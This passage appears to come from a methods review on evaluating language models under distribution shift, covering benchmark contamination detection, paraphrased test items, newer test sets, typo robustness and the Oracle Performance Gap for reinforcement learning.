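*Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1-preview and two Llama 3 models on a new inference dataset built around particular grammatical constructions. Demonstrations from SNLI did not improve accuracy, but those from the new dataset did, especially for GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama. This is a clear target drop for prompted models, unlike most of the BOSS results. The new dataset may need knowledge that SNLI doesn't test, as the paper argues. Or target demonstrations may have helped little in BOSS because the models already knew those older, popular datasets from training.

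### Checking for contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test examples. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) built an index for searching web-sized collections. It checked 1,000 test items from SQuAD, the BOSS source for question answering, and classed 401 as contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text for pretraining. It classed only 27 as contaminated in a January 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Knowing that a model was trained on web text is therefore not enough to tell whether it has seen a given test set.

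Without the training data, or an index of it, researchers have to look for signs of familiarity in the model's behaviour. One common measure, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely words in a text, on the theory that a text seen in training contains fewer surprises. The signal from a single text is weak, so a method called LLM Dataset Inference combines many texts:

1. Take the suspect dataset and a reference set of similar texts that the model has certainly not seen.
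2. Calculate several measures of familiarity for every text, such as perplexity and Min-K% Prob.
3. Train a simple classifier on part of both sets to combine the measures.
4. On the remaining texts, test whether the suspect set looks more familiar than the reference set. A p-value below 0.1 counts as a detection.

The suspect and reference sets must come from the same distribution. If the suspect set contains film reviews and the reference set contains legal contracts, the model may appear to have seen the reviews in training just because they are easier to predict. The researcher could then mistake the domain shift they wanted to study for contamination.

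Another method, CoDeC, uses demonstrations. For each text x in a dataset D, it compares the text's average log-likelihood with and without another example from D in front of it:

Δ(x) = log p(x | example from D) − log p(x)

The contamination score is the share of texts for which Δ(x) is negative. Adding an example from the same dataset usually helps a model that wasn't trained on that dataset, because it shows the format and vocabulary, but it does little for a model that was. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), which introduced CoDeC, reports an AUC of 99.9% for separating training datasets from unseen ones.

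Zarzecki and colleagues found much weaker results in an audit of 25 models. In one part, they took four text collections with separate training and test portions and checked whether each method could identify which portion Pythia models of four sizes had been trained on. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. CoDeC was right in 16, because it flagged every portion as contaminated. A method that replaces the reference set with synthetic text was right in 12. Over the whole audit, 201 of 335 outcomes were correct. CoDeC's good result in its own paper is consistent with this, since recognising a familiar kind of dataset is easier than distinguishing its training portion from its test portion. But researchers who want to know whether a test set leaked usually need the harder distinction.

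Boglioni and colleagues ran into typical difficulties when they tried a successor of Min-K% Prob on their inference datasets, along with a method that prompts a model to complete test examples. Both were inconclusive in most cases. Searching OLMo2's public training data directly was harder than they had expected because most tools rely on enormous indexes. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors for single texts did little better than guessing on large language models. It also distinguishes an invalid audit, where the reference data don't match the suspect data, from an underpowered one, which is too small to detect real contamination. An inconclusive result from an underpowered audit is not evidence that the data are clean.

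Boglioni and colleagues say that the models had apparently not memorised the test sets outright. The models' scores support this, since a model that had memorised PAWS would score higher than 49.7% on it. Contamination is generally a much bigger worry for high scores than for low ones.

### Paraphrases of the test set

Searches for matching text miss training examples that pose a test problem in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call training on such examples soft contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems. A model that learns to solve a semantic duplicate could also solve the benchmark problem. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems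 in CodeForces, a set from programming contests. No standard method of removing test data from a training set caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half. Fine-tuning on texts that were only similar in topic barely changed accuracy. When duplicates made up only four in 10,000 training examples, which they estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the held-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

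The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, so Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. For MuSR, that conclusion rests on a weak comparison, because the related benchmark was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, barely above the 24% expected from guessing. A model could improve quite a lot at reasoning and still show no gain there. The gain on the held-out half is more secure, and it means that the model had not seen those individual problems but was no longer unfamiliar with their distribution. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR problems, so the MuSR result shows only what could happen.

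### Test data newer than the model

Yuan and colleagues concluded that change over time was the only confirmed shift for large language models, and they asked for test data newer than the models' training data. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) follows this advice. It measures sentiment and sarcasm classification on BESSTIE because researchers have reused SST-2 and MNLI so heavily. BESSTIE covers several varieties of English, and its public version dates from after July 2024.

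If all of a model's training ended before a dataset was public, the model can't have memorised that dataset's labels. However, a published cutoff date may not cover instruction tuning. A new dataset isn't necessarily out-of-distribution, since restaurant reviews from last month, for example, are much like those from last year. Its texts may also have been online for years before someone collected and labelled them.

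New problems written by the same method as older ones are a particular concern. Accuracy on the held-out half of MuSR rose by about 20 points, even though those problems were as unseen as a fresh set would be. A high score on a fresh set of MuSR problems would therefore rule out memorised answers but not practice on near-copies of the older problems.

The protection also ends when developers train the next model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that no detector can certify that a benchmark will stay uncontaminated, and it recommends recording the time between a benchmark's release and a model's cutoff.

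### Where the source is still known

Researchers can still identify a source when they do some of the training themselves. A reward model, for example, learns to score answers by training on pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Those pairs are the source, and another team's pairs can be the target, although the two groups of raters may have wanted different things from an answer.

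The test is simplest to apply to fine-tuned classifiers. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise which language model wrote a response, using responses to prompts from four datasets. The table lists the datasets in descending order of in-distribution score.

| Trained on | Cosmopedia | UltraChat | WildChat | LmsysChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | **99.8** | 95.7 | 94.9 | 88.3 |
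| UltraChat | 98.9 | **96.3** | 92.4 | 89.9 |
| WildChat | 99.1 | 95.1 | **95.7** | 90.2 |
| LmsysChat | 97.2 | 94.7 | 92.0 | **91.8** |

The average drop is 1.9 points. The largest source drop is 11.5 points, from Cosmopedia to LmsysChat, but 8 of those points come from LmsysChat being harder, which leaves a target drop of 3.5. The researchers also know which model wrote each response, so the labels avoid the disagreements between annotators that affect most cross-source tests. For comparison, the detector of harmful prompts in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lost 4 to 8 points of F1 between datasets.

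A stricter solution is to control the pretraining data too. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, so any misspelled word was outside its training distribution. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the model, as measured with a sparse autoencoder.

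Suresh and colleagues also put typos into MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With errors in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. They also describe these inputs as OOD, but the web is full of typing errors, so the shift for these models is an assumption. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the models had never seen such text.

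Artificial languages allow a fair comparison of fine-tuning and prompting because no website contains them. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used both methods to teach models formal languages. Fine-tuning did better on the language the models had been taught, and the two methods did about equally well on increasingly distant languages. The first result agrees with BOSS. The second suggests that prompting's advantage on the BOSS targets may have come from what the models had already learned about English text and popular datasets, although formal languages differ greatly from film reviews.

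### Training on the test set on purpose

Reinforcement learning on a single set of problems also has a known source. The model attempts each problem, and the training rewards it when the final answer is correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* with a measure called the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG). They train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another, the "oracle", directly on its test set. Both copies then take the test:

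OPG = [P(oracle) − P(trained on training set)] / P(oracle)

Here P is accuracy on the test set. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with supervised fine-tuning for comparison. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce written answers, which for this training set included worked solutions.

| | MATH | GSM8K | DeepScaler | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 68.8 | 88.4 | 35.7 | 52.2 |
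| Reinforcement learning, training set | 74.0 | 91.7 | 42.4 | 75.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, test set | 74.0 | 91.9 | 42.6 | 75.6 |
| OPG, reinforcement learning | −0.05% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Supervised, training set | 42.0 | 75.4 | 23.5 | 35.5 |
| Supervised, test set | 64.2 | 79.0 | 36.8 | 52.2 |
| OPG, supervised | 34.6% | 4.7% | 36.0% | 32.0% |

Training models with reinforcement learning on the test problems themselves worked hardly better than training them on the training set. Chen and colleagues infer that the two sets are too alike for the test to reveal differences in generalisation.

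The numerator of the OPG is similar to the target drop. Both keep the test fixed and measure how much better a model would do if its training data matched the test more closely. However, the target drop trains the comparison model on other examples from the target, while the oracle trains on the test problems themselves. The OPG also normally compares two halves of one benchmark, so it involves no change of domain, and it divides the difference by the oracle's score.

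A target drop of zero is a good result, but Chen and colleagues treat an OPG of zero as a fault in the benchmark. An OPG of zero could equally mean that the model learned everything it could from the training problems and applied it fully to new ones. Reinforcement learning also gives a model no written answers to copy, so the oracle may have had little chance to memorise anything.

The large gaps for supervised fine-tuning are not a sound basis for comparison. On MATH and GSM8K, the supervised oracle did worse than the original model despite having trained on the test answers, and on HeadQA it did no better, so it can't have been an upper limit on performance. The training seems to have damaged the models' ability to reason, and the gap partly measures how much damage each version did.

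Chen and colleagues argue that leaked data do not explain the near-zero gap, because reinforcement learning improved on the original model. That improvement doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that had seen both halves of a benchmark in pretraining could still improve by learning to present its answers properly.

Their other tests are more like cross-source tests. Models trained on the harder levels of MATH did well on the easier ones, but models trained on the easier levels struggled with harder problems. Calderon and colleagues predicted this asymmetry with their example of elementary and graduate mathematics.

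In another experiment, they trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80, sorted by their distance in meaning from the training problems. The table shows how many points each model's accuracy changed after this training.

| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
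| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Comparing each model's scores on the same problems before and after the narrow training cancels out differences in difficulty between the groups, and it doesn't require a list of everything in the pretraining data. With 80 problems per group, a loss of 2.5 points is only two problems, so it is uncertain whether narrow training hurts performance on distant problems. There is much better evidence that the benefit shrinks as problems get more distant, because the gain declines steadily across all five groups in both models.
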